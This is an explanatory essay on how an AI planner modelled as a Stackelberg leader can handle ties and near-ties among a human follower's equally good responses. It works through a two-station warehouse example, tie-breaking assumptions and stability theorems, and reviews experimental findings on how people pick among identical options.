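# Planning for a human partner who is indifferent: how an AI should handle ties between equally good human responses

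## The problem of predicting someone who is indifferent

A Stackelberg game is a model in which two parties decide in turn. The leader commits to an action first, and the follower sees it and then chooses what is best for itself. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 to describe a market with two firms, one strong enough to work out in advance how its rival will react. In *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, Salas (2024) calculates that in a simple market of this kind, the leader earns an eighth more and the follower about 44 per cent less than if both firms decided at once.

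The same model fits software that plans around people. An AI system chooses a schedule, a route or an amount of help, a person sees it and responds, and the system can judge its plan only by predicting that response. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) models warehouse work this way. A collaborative robot chooses how much to assist with each picking task, anticipating the worker's reaction, and the worker then chooses how much effort to put in. Salas remarks that the problem can be treated as the leader's alone rather than as a game, with the follower present only as a model that the leader uses for prediction. This is the natural reading for an AI planner.

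In principle, an AI can predict a person's response by working out which response is best for that person, but this fails when two responses are equally good for them. One may serve the AI's objective very well and the other very badly, so the AI has to assume something about which one the person will choose.

### Commitments and best responses

A commitment is a policy that the leader fixes in advance and the follower can observe. It may be mixed, meaning the leader randomises between actions or divides its time between them in set shares. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, give the example of an airport with six terminals and only four bomb-sniffing dog teams. The airport commits to a probability of sending a team to each terminal. Anyone who watches long enough can learn these probabilities but still can't know where the dogs will be tomorrow.

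A small game in the same paper shows what the leader gains by committing. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays a, which beats b in either column, the follower plays c, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to b instead, the follower does better with d, and the leader gets 3. Committing to play a and b with equal probability raises the leader's average to 3.5, because the follower still prefers d, which is worth 1 to the follower against 0.5 for c. The leader can keep gaining by raising the probability of a until it reaches two thirds, where c and d are worth the same to the follower.

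Some notation helps from here on. Write $x$ for the leader's commitment, $y$ for the follower's action, and $L(x,y)$ and $F(x,y)$ for the payoffs of leader and follower. A best response is a follower action that no other action beats, by the follower's own payoff, against the leader's commitment. The best responses to $x$ form a set:

$$BR(x)=\{\,y : F(x,y)\ge F(x,y')\ \text{for every available } y'\,\}$$

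Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, define the set of best responses for followers who may also randomise. This changes little, because a randomised response is a best response only if every action in the mixture is a best response. There is a tie when $BR(x)$ contains two or more actions. There is a near-tie when another action gives the follower a payoff that is lower than the best response's by less than some small amount $\delta$.

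In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, this set is the set of greedy actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches best response with greedy choice, which means holding the other party's policy fixed and taking an action with the highest value. A lone agent can ignore ties because any mixture of its top actions brings it the same, optimal value, but a leader has to consider the follower's ties because those actions are equal in value to the follower, and that comparison does not involve $L$.

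### The two-station example

Suppose an AI helper divides its day between station A, which makes parts, and station B, which finishes them. A worker sees the helper's schedule and picks one station for the day.

| | Worker at A | Worker at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper at A** | output 4, worker's payoff 3 | output 2, worker's payoff 0 |
| **Helper at B** | output 10, worker's payoff 0 | output 0, worker's payoff 2 |

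Output is highest when the worker makes parts at A and the helper finishes them at B. If both are at A, parts pile up unfinished and are worth only 4. If they swap places, the helper makes parts slowly and output is 2. If both are at B, there are no parts to finish. The worker values help only at the station where they are standing. That help is worth 3 to them at A, where the job is heavier, and 2 at B. Help at the other station still counts in full towards the AI's objective, which is the total output of both stations.

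Now let the helper spend a share $x$ of its time at A and the rest at B. Averaging each column of the table with weights $x$ and $1-x$ gives the payoffs:

- worker at A: the worker gets $3x$, and output is $10-6x$;
- worker at B: the worker gets $2(1-x)$, and output is $2x$.

The worker is indifferent when $3x=2(1-x)$, or $x=0.4$, where either station is worth 1.2. The worker goes to B if the AI gives less help than that at A, and goes to A if it gives more. The AI gains from having the worker at A, but once the worker is there, it also gains from each hour it moves to B. It therefore does better as $x$ gets closer to 0.4 from above.

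At 0.4, output is 7.6 if the worker goes to A and 0.8 if the worker goes to B. Nearly nine tenths of the day's possible output depends on a choice between two options that give the worker the same payoff. Bulinski and colleagues call an optimal commitment like this unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They call the difference, here 6.8, the gap.

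Ties matter even though an exact tie occurs only at $x=0.4$, because near-ties cover a range of $x$. The worker's two payoffs differ by $5x-2$, so they are within $\delta$ of each other whenever $x$ is within $\delta/5$ of 0.4. With $\delta=0.1$, that range runs from 0.38 to 0.42. At $x=0.41$, the worker gets 1.23 at A and 1.18 at B, and real people may not notice such a difference. In a thought experiment by Duncan Luce, a coffee drinker cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, whether or not they like sweet coffee.

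### Hidden preferences and mistakes

A worker who goes to B when the AI expected A has not necessarily broken a tie. Pita and colleagues list other explanations: the person may fail to pick the best action, may misperceive the leader's commitment, or may have payoffs that the leader does not know. But at $x=0.4$, where A and B are equally good for the worker, the AI cannot predict the choice even if the worker reads the schedule correctly and calculates perfectly, and the AI knows every payoff exactly.

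More information can solve the problem of unknown payoffs. Suppose help at A is worth 2.5 to the worker instead of 3. At $x=0.4$ the worker then gets 1.0 at A and 1.2 at B, and so goes to B; the true tie is at about $x=0.444$. Goodwill can also move the tie. If the worker also cares about total output, with a weight of one hundredth, the worker prefers A at $x=0.4$ and the tie moves down to about $x=0.386$. In both cases the AI had the wrong payoffs, and learning the right ones lets it locate the tie but not predict what the worker will do there.

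Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*, make a related distinction between data uncertainty, when some of the numbers in the problem are unknown, and decision uncertainty, when the leader is unsure how the follower will react. They treat the choice among tied responses as a further question. In one of their examples, the follower minimises $(-0.1+u)\,y$, and the leader does not know $u$. If $u$ is below 0.1, the follower takes the largest $y$ allowed, and if it is above 0.1, the smallest. At exactly 0.1 the coefficient is zero and every allowed $y$ is equally good, so a leader who has planned for every possible $u$ still needs a rule for ties.

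It is hard to tell these cases apart by watching behaviour. If the worker goes to B every day at $x=0.4$, an AI that learns preferences by watching will conclude that the worker likes B better, even if the worker is indifferent. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, shows how this error can lead to a worse decision. A planner chooses between two options for two people. One strictly prefers the first option, and the other is indifferent but happens to pick the second. The planner mistakes that pick for a preference, wrongly concludes that the two people disagree, and passes up a change that would help one without hurting the other.

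In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested adding a small bonus to the option that the person did not choose, a remedy that Danan makes precise. Any bonus, however small, should change the choice of someone who was indifferent, while a small enough bonus should not change the choice of someone with a strict preference. Danan proves that an observer can use this method to recover preferences uniquely if the preferences are continuous, some slightly better option always exists nearby, and people always choose what they strictly prefer. At the two stations, the AI could raise $x$ from 0.4 to 0.41, which makes A better by 0.05. A worker who then switches to A was either indifferent before or preferred B by less than 0.05. No bonus of finite size can distinguish these two cases, which is another reason to treat ties and near-ties together.

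Mistakes call for a different check, based on how often the person picks each option. A mistake leaves the person worse off, whereas either choice in a tie is equally good, so we would expect mistakes to be rarer than tied options when the person faces the same choice repeatedly. *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) describes a method by Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva that uses this difference. It treats the options a person picks often as equally good, and those picked less often than some threshold as errors. The threshold is a judgement call, and the method can't detect a tie that the person settles by habit, always picking the same side, a case that Savage's bonus handles better.

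Bouacida's own experiment suggests that ties are common. The 214 participants chose among four small paid tasks (addition, spell-checking, copying and a memory task). Most of them could name as many tasks as they liked from each menu, and a random draw then picked one of those they had named. They went through all eleven possible menus with no bonus for naming more than one task, and again with a bonus of up to one cent. About 54 per cent of all the choices named several tasks, and only 15 per cent of people always named a single task when there was no bonus. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of this, since people who had practised the tasks beforehand showed more definite preferences, but indifference was still common among them. It was common even though Bouacida had picked this kind of task because earlier work had found that people had strong preferences over such tasks.

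### Three assumptions about the tie

Until someone specifies how the follower breaks ties, the leader's problem is, in the word that Salas and others use, ill-posed: at a tie, $L$ has several values and there is no single number to maximise. The tie-breaking rule is whatever determines which of the tied actions the follower takes. A leader that does not know the rule can assume the most favourable response, the least favourable one, or a probability for each:

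$$\text{optimistic:}\quad \max_x\ \max_{y\in BR(x)} L(x,y)$$

$$\text{pessimistic:}\quad \max_x\ \min_{y\in BR(x)} L(x,y)$$

$$\text{probabilistic:}\quad \max_x\ \sum_{y\in BR(x)} \pi(y\mid x)\,L(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the follower takes action $y$ when the commitment is $x$. In all three formulas the follower chooses from $BR(x)$, so it never gives up any of its own payoff. At $x=0.4$ the AI's plan is worth 7.6 under the optimistic assumption and 0.8 under the pessimistic one. If the worker tosses a coin, the expected output is 4.2, and if the worker goes to A with probability $p$, this expected output is $0.8+6.8p$. The best $x$ may differ between assumptions, and under the pessimistic one there may be no best $x$ at all.

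Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe the favourable follower as cooperative and the unfavourable one as adversarial. These words describe the follower's effect on the leader better than the follower's motives. A worker who picks B because it is nearer the canteen, a preference too slight to appear in the payoffs, reduces output just as much as one who picks B out of dislike for the helper.

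Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, extended Stackelberg's idea to followers with more than one rational response. The pessimistic version looked for a strategy that caps the leader's cost whichever of those responses the follower chooses. Pita and colleagues credit Leitmann with the optimistic version as well. The optimistic solution is usually called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the pessimistic one, where it exists, the weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Pita and colleagues trace these names to *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (Alj, Breton and Haurie, 1988).

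The probabilistic version is newer than the other two. Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri (2026), in *A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games*, attribute it to work by Lina Mallozzi and Jacqueline Morgan in the mid-1990s. The value of the probabilistic version always lies between the optimistic and pessimistic values when those exist. Putting all the probability on the best or worst response gives the optimistic or pessimistic problem, respectively. The leader can compute both extremes from the payoffs alone, but someone has to supply the probabilities, which Caruso and colleagues stress are an extra ingredient of the game.

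## Finding the ties that matter in a plan

In the two-station example, the worker is indifferent under exactly one schedule. An AI that picked schedules at random would almost never produce this tie, but an AI that maximises output does, for a reason that applies to many other plans.

### Why optimisation leads to ties

If the worker chooses A, output is $10-6x$, so the AI lowers $x$ as far as it can without making the worker switch to B. It stops at 0.4, where the worker is indifferent between A and B.

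The small game from Pita and colleagues also ended at such a boundary. In a similar game from Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011), the leader earns 2.49 by playing one action with probability 0.49 and 2.499 by playing it with probability 0.499. The leader's payoff keeps rising as the probability approaches 0.5, where the follower becomes indifferent. Researchers generally assume that the indifferent follower still makes the choice the leader wants, because otherwise the game would have no optimal commitment.

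The standard method for computing a commitment, which Conitzer and Korzhyk also describe, leads to the same boundary. It takes each follower action $y$ in turn and finds the commitment that is best for the leader among those that make $y$ a best response:

$$\max_x\ L(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x,y)\ge F(x,y')\ \text{for every } y'$$

The leader then keeps the best of these solutions. To get the worker to choose A, the AI maximises $10-6x$ subject to $3x\ge 2(1-x)$, which gives $x=0.4$ and an output of 7.6. To get the worker to choose B, it maximises $2x$ subject to the reverse inequality, which again gives $x=0.4$ but an output of 0.8. The AI therefore plans for A. Because the $\ge$ sign allows equality, anyone who uses this method adopts the optimistic assumption, perhaps without noticing. But the method makes ties easy to find, because every constraint that holds with equality at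 the solution marks another best response.

Larger problems can produce several ties at once. In a security game, a defender divides guards among targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Giving one target more protection than it needs leaves less for the others, so algorithms that avoid this waste usually leave the attacker indifferent between several targets. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) conclude that ties are "not rare corner cases". In one of their examples, a defender with a single guard covers one target with probability 1/5 and three others with probability 4/15 each, and the attacker is indifferent between all four.

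Ties also arise in games with several moves. *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (2022) includes a game in which the follower can stay or exit. Under the leader's best commitment, the follower gets 0 whether it stays or exits, but the leader gets 4.5 if the follower stays and nothing if it exits.

Some optimal plans are not at the boundary. Suppose output were 12 rather than 4 when the helper and the worker are both at A. With the worker at A, output would then be $10+2x$, which rises with $x$, so the AI would keep the helper at A all day. The worker would prefer A by 3, so there would be no tie. The original example has a tie because the AI needs the helper at A to attract the worker there but would rather use the helper at B.

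### The pure-or-unstable theorems

A commitment is pure if the leader takes a single action with certainty, and mixed otherwise. An optimal commitment is unstable if a tied response would leave the leader worse off, as at the two stations. Bulinski and colleagues allow any payoffs for the follower and draw the leader's payoffs at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that with probability one there is a single optimal commitment, and that it is either pure or both mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimum is also stable.

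The two stations show how the proof works. The worker's payoffs divide the AI's possible schedules into two regions, one from $x=0$ to $x=0.4$ where B is a best response, and one from $x=0.4$ to $x=1$ where A is. Within each region, output changes at a constant rate, so it is highest at one end. The candidates for the best schedule are therefore 0, 0.4 and 1. The schedules 0 and 1 are pure, so the only mixed candidate is 0.4, where the regions meet and the worker is indifferent. In larger games the regions have more dimensions and the candidates are their corners, but a mixed optimum must still lie where at least two regions meet.

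A mixed optimum could still be stable if both tied responses happened to be worth the same to the leader. Call the outputs in the top row of the two-station table $a$ and $b$, and those in the bottom row $c$ and $d$. At $x=0.4$ the two responses give equal output only if

$$0.4a+0.6c=0.4b+0.6d$$

In the example, the left side is 7.6 and the right side is 0.8. When outputs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the two sides of an equation like this are equal with probability zero. A tie at a pure optimum would require two payoffs in the same row of the follower's table to be equal, which also has probability zero when the follower's payoffs are random, so a pure optimum is stable in that case.

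This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result, in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), that the leader's optimistic and pessimistic values are equal in games without special coincidences among the payoffs. Their result concerns the payoff the leader can approach by committing close to the optimum, whereas Bulinski and colleagues ask what happens at the optimum itself.

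At the optimum, a very small error about the follower's payoffs can cause the leader a major loss. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) traces this to a jump in the leader's payoff at that point. If help at A is worth 2.99 to the worker rather than 3, the worker goes to B at $x=0.4$, and output is 0.8 instead of 7.6.

A jump of a thousandth would hardly matter, so Bulinski and colleagues also bound the probability that the gap is small. They draw the leader's payoffs uniformly between $-W$ and $W$. Take one mixed commitment and two tied responses, and let $n$ be the number of actions the leader has. The probability that the two responses differ by at most $\Delta$ in their value to the leader is then at most

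$$\frac{n\Delta}{W}$$

This holds because the leader plays at least one of its $n$ actions with probability $1/n$ or more. With all other payoffs fixed, the difference is within $\Delta$ only if the payoff for that action falls in a range of width at most $2n\Delta$, out of a total width of $2W$. Adding up the probability that the difference is within $\Delta$ over all candidate commitments and all pairs of follower actions gives a bound for the whole game.

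The two-station layout has one mixed candidate and one pair of responses. If the four outputs were random numbers between 0 and 10, then $W$ would be 5, and the probability of a gap of 0.5 or less would be at most 0.2 (about 0.13 when calculated directly). The bound is much weaker in large games because the number of corners and pairs grows quickly, and it is uninformative once the sum exceeds 1.

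### What "almost all" leaves out

The theorems do not predict how often the optimum will be mixed. That depends partly on what the AI can do. If the helper had to spend the whole day at one station, the AI would choose A, output would be 4, and the worker would prefer A by 3. Allowing the helper to divide the day raises the best output to 7.6 but also creates the tie.

"Almost all" also means almost all games with randomly drawn payoffs, but workplaces, pay schemes and patrols aren't designed at random. Guo and colleagues discuss targets that are identical to an attacker, usually because they offer the same payoffs and the same patrols cover them, so the attacker is indifferent between them whatever the defender does. A worker would likewise be indifferent between two equivalent workbenches at station A. The theorem for fixed follower payoffs still applies here, but it no longer guarantees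 that a pure optimum is stable.

When people are content with a good enough outcome, ties can occur over a whole range of plans. Bulinski and colleagues study a version of this where the follower counts every outcome above a threshold as equally good. Suppose the worker wants help worth at least 1 over the day and doesn't care about getting more. Station A provides enough when $x$ is at least a third, and B provides enough when $x$ is at most a half. The worker is therefore indifferent between the stations under every schedule with $x$ between a third and a half.

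The most important exception for a helpful AI is a game in which both parties want the same thing. The theorems assume that the leader's payoffs are drawn independently of the follower's, so they do not cover games where the payoffs match by design.

### When ties are harmless

Suppose that the person and the AI have the same payoff, so that $L(x,y)=F(x,y)$ for every commitment and response, and that the person sees the commitment before responding. Any two best responses are worth the same to the person, by definition, and so they are worth the same to the AI. Near-ties are almost as safe. If a response falls short of the person's best by less than $\delta$, then

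$$L(x,y)=F(x,y)>\max_{y'}F(x,y')-\delta=\max_{y'}L(x,y')-\delta$$

and the AI also loses less than $\delta$. It doesn't matter why the person chose that response.

The AI's and the person's payoffs do not have to be identical. The AI's payoff may include a penalty that depends only on its commitment, since the person's choice does not change that penalty. The AI may also measure the shared goal on a different scale, although if its payoffs are ten times as large as the person's, a shortfall of $\delta$ in the person's payoff lowers the AI's by $10\delta$. If the two payoffs differ by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, responses that are tied for the person can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$ in value to the AI.

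If the worker at the two stations cared only about total output, there would be no tie, because working at A would always produce more than working at B. The AI could then keep the helper at B all day and get an output of 10.

A partly shared goal is not enough, however, and can even make the tie more dangerous. Suppose the worker still values help as before but also cares about output, with weight $w$. The worker is then indifferent at

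$$x=\frac{2-10w}{5-8w}$$

With $w=0.1$, this is about 0.238. An optimising AI would use the worker's goodwill to cut the help at A further. Output would then be about 8.6 if the worker went to A and 0.5 if the worker went to B, so the gap would rise from 6.8 to 8.1. The tie disappears only when $w$ is above 0.2, because the worker then strictly prefers A even with no help there.

### Two equally good joint plans

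Even when an AI and a person have the same payoffs, a tie can matter if the person has to act without seeing what the AI has chosen. Suppose each chooses one of two plans without seeing the other's choice, and both get 1 if they choose the same plan and 0 if they do not. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, point out that neither party has a reason to prefer one action over the other, so if they choose at random or by personal bias, they may choose different plans.

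An optimistic AI assumes that the person will pick the same plan it does, so it expects to score 1. To find what it can guarantee on average, let $q$ be the probability that the AI picks the first plan. It matches the person with probability $q$ if they pick the first plan, and $1-q$ if they pick the second. The smaller of these is never more than 0.5, so the best average score it can guarantee is 0.5, which it gets by tossing a fair coin. If the AI knows that 80 per cent of people favour the first plan, it can do better by always choosing that plan, which scores 0.8 on average. Choosing the first plan only 80 per cent of the time would score 0.68.

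Letting the person see the AI's choice solves the problem. If the AI visibly commits to the first plan, the person's only best response is to choose it too, and each gets 1. If the AI commits to a fair coin toss, the person is indifferent, but either response earns each of them 0.5 on average, as follows from the shared-payoff argument.

Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider this a common difficulty for robots that work with people. Even when the robot and the person have the same reward, they write, most real problems have several equilibria, and without some signal no one can know which one they will choose. Repeated play can help. When Claus and Boutilier had two simple learning programs play a matching game repeatedly, the programs soon coordinated, but they settled on each of the two plans in about half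 of the trials. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that even pairs of advanced language models often chose incompatible conventions, each worth 10, when a safe option would have guaranteed them 5.

### Listing and ranking the ties

Before looking for ties, a designer should establish what the person will have seen by the time they respond. If the person will not see the AI's choice, the designer needs to compare whole joint plans, as in the matching game. If the person will see it, the designer can check a proposed commitment $x$ as follows:

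1. Calculate the person's payoff for every available response, and list the responses within $\delta$ of the best.
2. Calculate the AI's payoff for each response on the list.
3. Subtract the lowest of these AI payoffs from the highest to get the spread, and rank the ties by their spread.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, define the list in the first step as

$$BR_\delta(x)=\{\,y : F(x,y)>\max_{y'}F(x,y')-\delta\,\}$$

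and the spread is then

$$S_\delta(x)=\max_{y\in BR_\delta(x)}L(x,y)-\min_{y\in BR_\delta(x)}L(x,y)$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the procedure gives these results for five schedules at the two stations:

| Share of time at A | Worker's payoff at A | Worker's payoff at B | Responses on the list | Output for each | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.30 | B | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 1.17 | 1.22 | A, B | 7.66, 0.78 | 6.88 |
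| 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 | A, B | 7.60, 0.80 | 6.80 |
| 0.41 | 1.23 | 1.18 | A, B | 7.54, 0.82 | 6.72 |
| 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.10 | A | 7.30 | 0 |

A spread of zero means the AI can predict its own payoff, though that payoff may be poor, as it is at 0.35. Checking nearby schedules also shows whether the AI can avoid a tie by adjusting its plan, as it can here by moving from 0.40 to 0.45. No schedule would remove a tie between two equivalent workbenches, but the AI can ignore that tie if output is the same at both, because the spread is then zero.

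The list depends on $\delta$, and the right $\delta$ depends on the units of the payoffs. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which simulates people and AI agents playing against each other, treats the top two actions as a near-tie when their values differ by less than 0.1. For the simulated people, these are perceived values, which may not match the objective payoffs. Gan and colleagues rescale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that a given $\delta$ means the same thing in every game. The worker's payoffs run from 0 to 3, so 0.1 in the table would be about 0.03 on that scale. A designer who is unsure about $\delta$ can record, for each alternative response, how much the person and the AI would each lose if the person chose it. At $x=0.45$, the worker would lose 0.25 by going to B and the AI would lose 6.4, which is worth knowing even though B is not on the list.

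If the person can choose from a continuous range, such as how fast to work, the designer can't list every response. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, instead solve a second optimisation problem to find the near-optimal response that does the most harm. They focus mainly on responses that break one of the leader's constraints. In one example, the leader needs the follower to choose at least 1, and the follower's best choice is exactly 1. With $\delta=0.1$, the follower might choose anything from 0.9 to 1, and every value below 1 breaks the constraint. So before ranking ties by payoff, it makes sense to check whether any listed response would miss a deadline or break a safety limit.

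Tasks with many steps need a list for each point where the person makes a choice. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) presents something similar for a robot and a person who repair devices on a small grid. The method first calculates how good each pair of actions would be if the person could also control the robot. It then builds a model of the person that includes optimal and near-optimal actions, and drops any action with a probability below 0.1. The number of branches grows quickly. In one version of the task, which needed 15 steps, a model with 50 nodes covered only 13, while a model with 100 nodes covered enough to finish.

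In such a task, the AI's payoff for each response has to include everything that happens afterwards. The designer can calculate this by working backwards from the end, tracking the highest and lowest totals that later ties allow. Multiplying each spread by the probability that the tie will come up also helps. A tie with a spread of 1 that comes up every day puts 30 units of output at risk in a month, while a tie with a spread of 6.8 that comes up once a month puts only 6.8 at risk.

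## How people pick between options worth the same to them

Ranking the ties shows how much depends on the person's response, but an AI also needs to estimate which response to expect. Experiments with identical objects show that indifferent people usually don't choose each option with equal probability. They also show that probabilities measured in one setting often don't hold in another.

### Picking and choosing

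*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of taking an option. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition that a person chooses when differences in their preferences determine which option they take. A person picks when they have no such differences in preference but take an option anyway. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest offered a bowl of seemingly identical sweets. The guest may take only one and would rather have one than none, so they have a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one. Leibniz thought real choice was impossible in such a case, since "choice must have some reason or principle".

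The worker at the two stations is in the guest's position when $x=0.4$. A pick made without a reason still has causes, such as which sweet is closest to the guest's hand. If the same causes act on most people, an observer can predict picks that the people making them could not justify.

### Position on a shelf or table

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had passers-by choose between four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent took the rightmost pair and 12 per cent the leftmost, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed success. One team found the same bias with athletic socks, but only when people were short of time.

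In *Choices from Identical Options*, Christenfeld (1995) found that people tended to choose from the middle of a set of identical items. When a product filled three rows of a supermarket shelf, shoppers took 52 per cent of their items from the middle row. With four rows, 71 per cent came from the middle two. People also avoided the ends when they chose a public toilet stall or marked a box on a questionnaire. But they avoided the middle when choosing between routes with the same length and number of turns. In mazes, on maps and on foot across a campus, they tended to take the first or last route, and the last was the most popular overall.

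Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in three Japanese stores but found no preference for the middle. Of 616 items that shoppers took from four-row displays, exactly half came from the middle two rows, the share expected by chance. Instead, each row's share rose steadily from left to right. In a campus cafeteria with three bins of chopsticks, photographs of what remained suggested that about 46 per cent of the pairs taken came from the right-hand bin and about 24 per cent from the left-hand bin.

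The researchers suspect that which hand a person uses matters most. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly to monitor them. This led people to shop with a particular hand without being told to. Each shelf held four identical objects. People using their right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and people using their left hand took 63 per cent from the leftmost. This is the largest effect in this literature.

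Magicians rely on a similar habit when they want a spectator to take a particular card. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) laid four cards face down in a row in front of 100 people, then repeated the experiment with another 100. In the first experiment, 55 per cent took the third card from their left, which is easy to reach with the right hand. In the second, where everyone had to use their right hand, 48 per cent took it. That figure was 60 per cent when the experimenter asked people to "push" a card, but only 36 per cent when she asked them to "choose" one and then push it.

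People were also poor judges of their own bias. In the first experiment, those who took the third card guessed that 40 per cent of others would do the same, and they felt just as free as those who took another card. A designer who asks workers how they would settle a tie may therefore learn very little.

### Middle or edges

In *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* (2015), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tried to explain why an option's position affects choices in such different ways. She recalls in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019) that the puzzle began with two students. One found that people guessing in multiple-choice tests favour the middle answers. The other expected the same from restaurant menus but found a small but persistent advantage for the first and last dishes.

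Bar-Hillel argues that people process these displays differently. They don't need to read identical cereal boxes, so they take the one they see first and reach most easily, which is often in the middle. They read a menu one item at a time, and people generally remember the beginning and end of a sequence best. Other people's interests can override both effects. People avoid conspicuous places when hiding an answer and choose them when trying to meet a friend.

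The part of this account about reaching is disputed. In *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* (2016), Rodway, Schepman and Thoma point to evidence that the effect depends on whether the items are pleasant or unpleasant. Reach can't easily explain that, since an unpleasant object in the middle is just as close as a pleasant one. They think people use a rule of thumb that the best things are placed in the middle. The experiments with hands and cards support Bar-Hillel, but reach cannot be the full explanation. People also prefer the centre of a computer screen, where a mouse reaches every point about equally well.

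The preference for the middle option varies in size as well as direction. In *Centrality preferences in choices among similar options*, Shaw and colleagues (2000) found that 68 per cent of people took the middle one of three highlighters or questionnaires, about twice the 33 per cent expected by chance. In a study of five-item displays described in *The Psychologist*, people took the central item about 23 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

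### Labels

Real options usually have names as well as positions. Wolff (2021), in *The Lottery Player's Fallacy*, asked 140 people to bet on one of four boxes in a row. A die then selected a box, and each person was paid €12 if they had bet on it and €4 otherwise, so every box was worth the same. Each person bet with eleven different sets of labels on the boxes.

The third box was the most popular, or tied for most popular, in eight of the eleven label sets, but its share ranged from 19 to 69 per cent. It reached 69 per cent when the labels were "hate", "detest", "love" and "dislike", in that order. When the boxes were an ace, a two, a three and a joker, people preferred the two ends. Wolff explained most of the variation with a few properties of each box: how central it was, how much it stood out, how typical of the set it seemed and whether its label was pleasant. The set of labels was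 small and rather odd, as Wolff acknowledges, so the exact weights of these properties may not hold elsewhere.

The table compares some of these results. Each row gives the percentage of picks for each of four options of equal value, from left to right.

| Task | Leftmost | Second | Third | Rightmost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical stockings | 12 | 17 | 31 | 40 |
| Japanese supermarket shelves | 21 | 23 | 27 | 29 |
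| Mock shop, right hand | 8 | 8 | 22 | 62 |
| Mock shop, left hand | 63 | 17 | 13 | 7 |
| Bets on boxes labelled A, B, A, A | 13 | 33 | 41 | 13 |
| Bets on an ace, a two, a three and a joker | 33 | 14 | 19 | 34 |

### Picking again and again

Most of these experiments tested single picks, but the worker picks a station every day. Hübner (2022), in *Position biases in sequential location selection*, asked 83 people to place ten dots in an empty square on a screen, each where a raindrop might fall. The dots clustered at the centre, along the diagonals and along the lines that divide the square into quarters. They were spread more evenly when the earlier dots stayed visible. Across three experiments, Hübner found that people planned some of their dots in advance, and that different people placed their first few dots in similar orders.

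Earlier picks can make people more likely to repeat a choice or to switch. Hübner reviews work showing that people who try to imitate a series of coin tosses switch between heads and tails too often. One explanation is that they are suppressing an automatic tendency to repeat their last response. A worker who is not trying to look random may repeat yesterday's pick, though none of these experiments tested that.

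Repeatedly picking one option may end the tie. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes experiments in which people chose between two things they had rated about equally. Afterwards, they rated their choice higher than before and the other option lower. Some of this change may reflect a slight preference that the first ratings missed. But if picking does change preferences, a worker who happens to start at B may come to like B better, and the AI will then face a preference that did not exist when it made its plan.

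People may also avoid the decision. Redelmeier (1995) studied doctors and legislators, and concluded that extra options can make people more likely to keep things as they are by making the decision harder. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option*, cites a survey in which difficulty settling on one product was among the main reasons shoppers delayed a purchase. The options in these studies were not exact ties, so the numbers do not carry over to the two stations. Still, a designer should probably add "stays where they were yesterday" and "waits" to the list of possible responses.

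### Indifference, indecision and hidden preference

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers made the options equal. At work, however, a person who seems indifferent may have a slight preference that the AI's payoffs leave out, or may be unable to compare the options at all. Economists call preferences incomplete when a person cannot rank some pairs of options. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that if preferences are complete, choosing one option shows that the person considers it at least as good as the other. If the person cannot compare the two, the choice does not show this.

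Savage's small bonus can help to separate these cases. Suppose the AI raises $x$ in small steps from 0.40, making A slightly better each time:

- An indifferent worker goes to A at the first step.
- A worker with a hidden liking for B worth 0.1 stays there until $x$ passes 0.42, and then switches for good.
- An undecided worker may go either way over a whole range of schedules.

Such a range could arise if the worker knows only that help at A is worth between 2.5 and 3.5. The true tie could then be anywhere from about 0.364 to 0.444, so the worker still can't tell which option is better after a move from 0.40 to 0.41.

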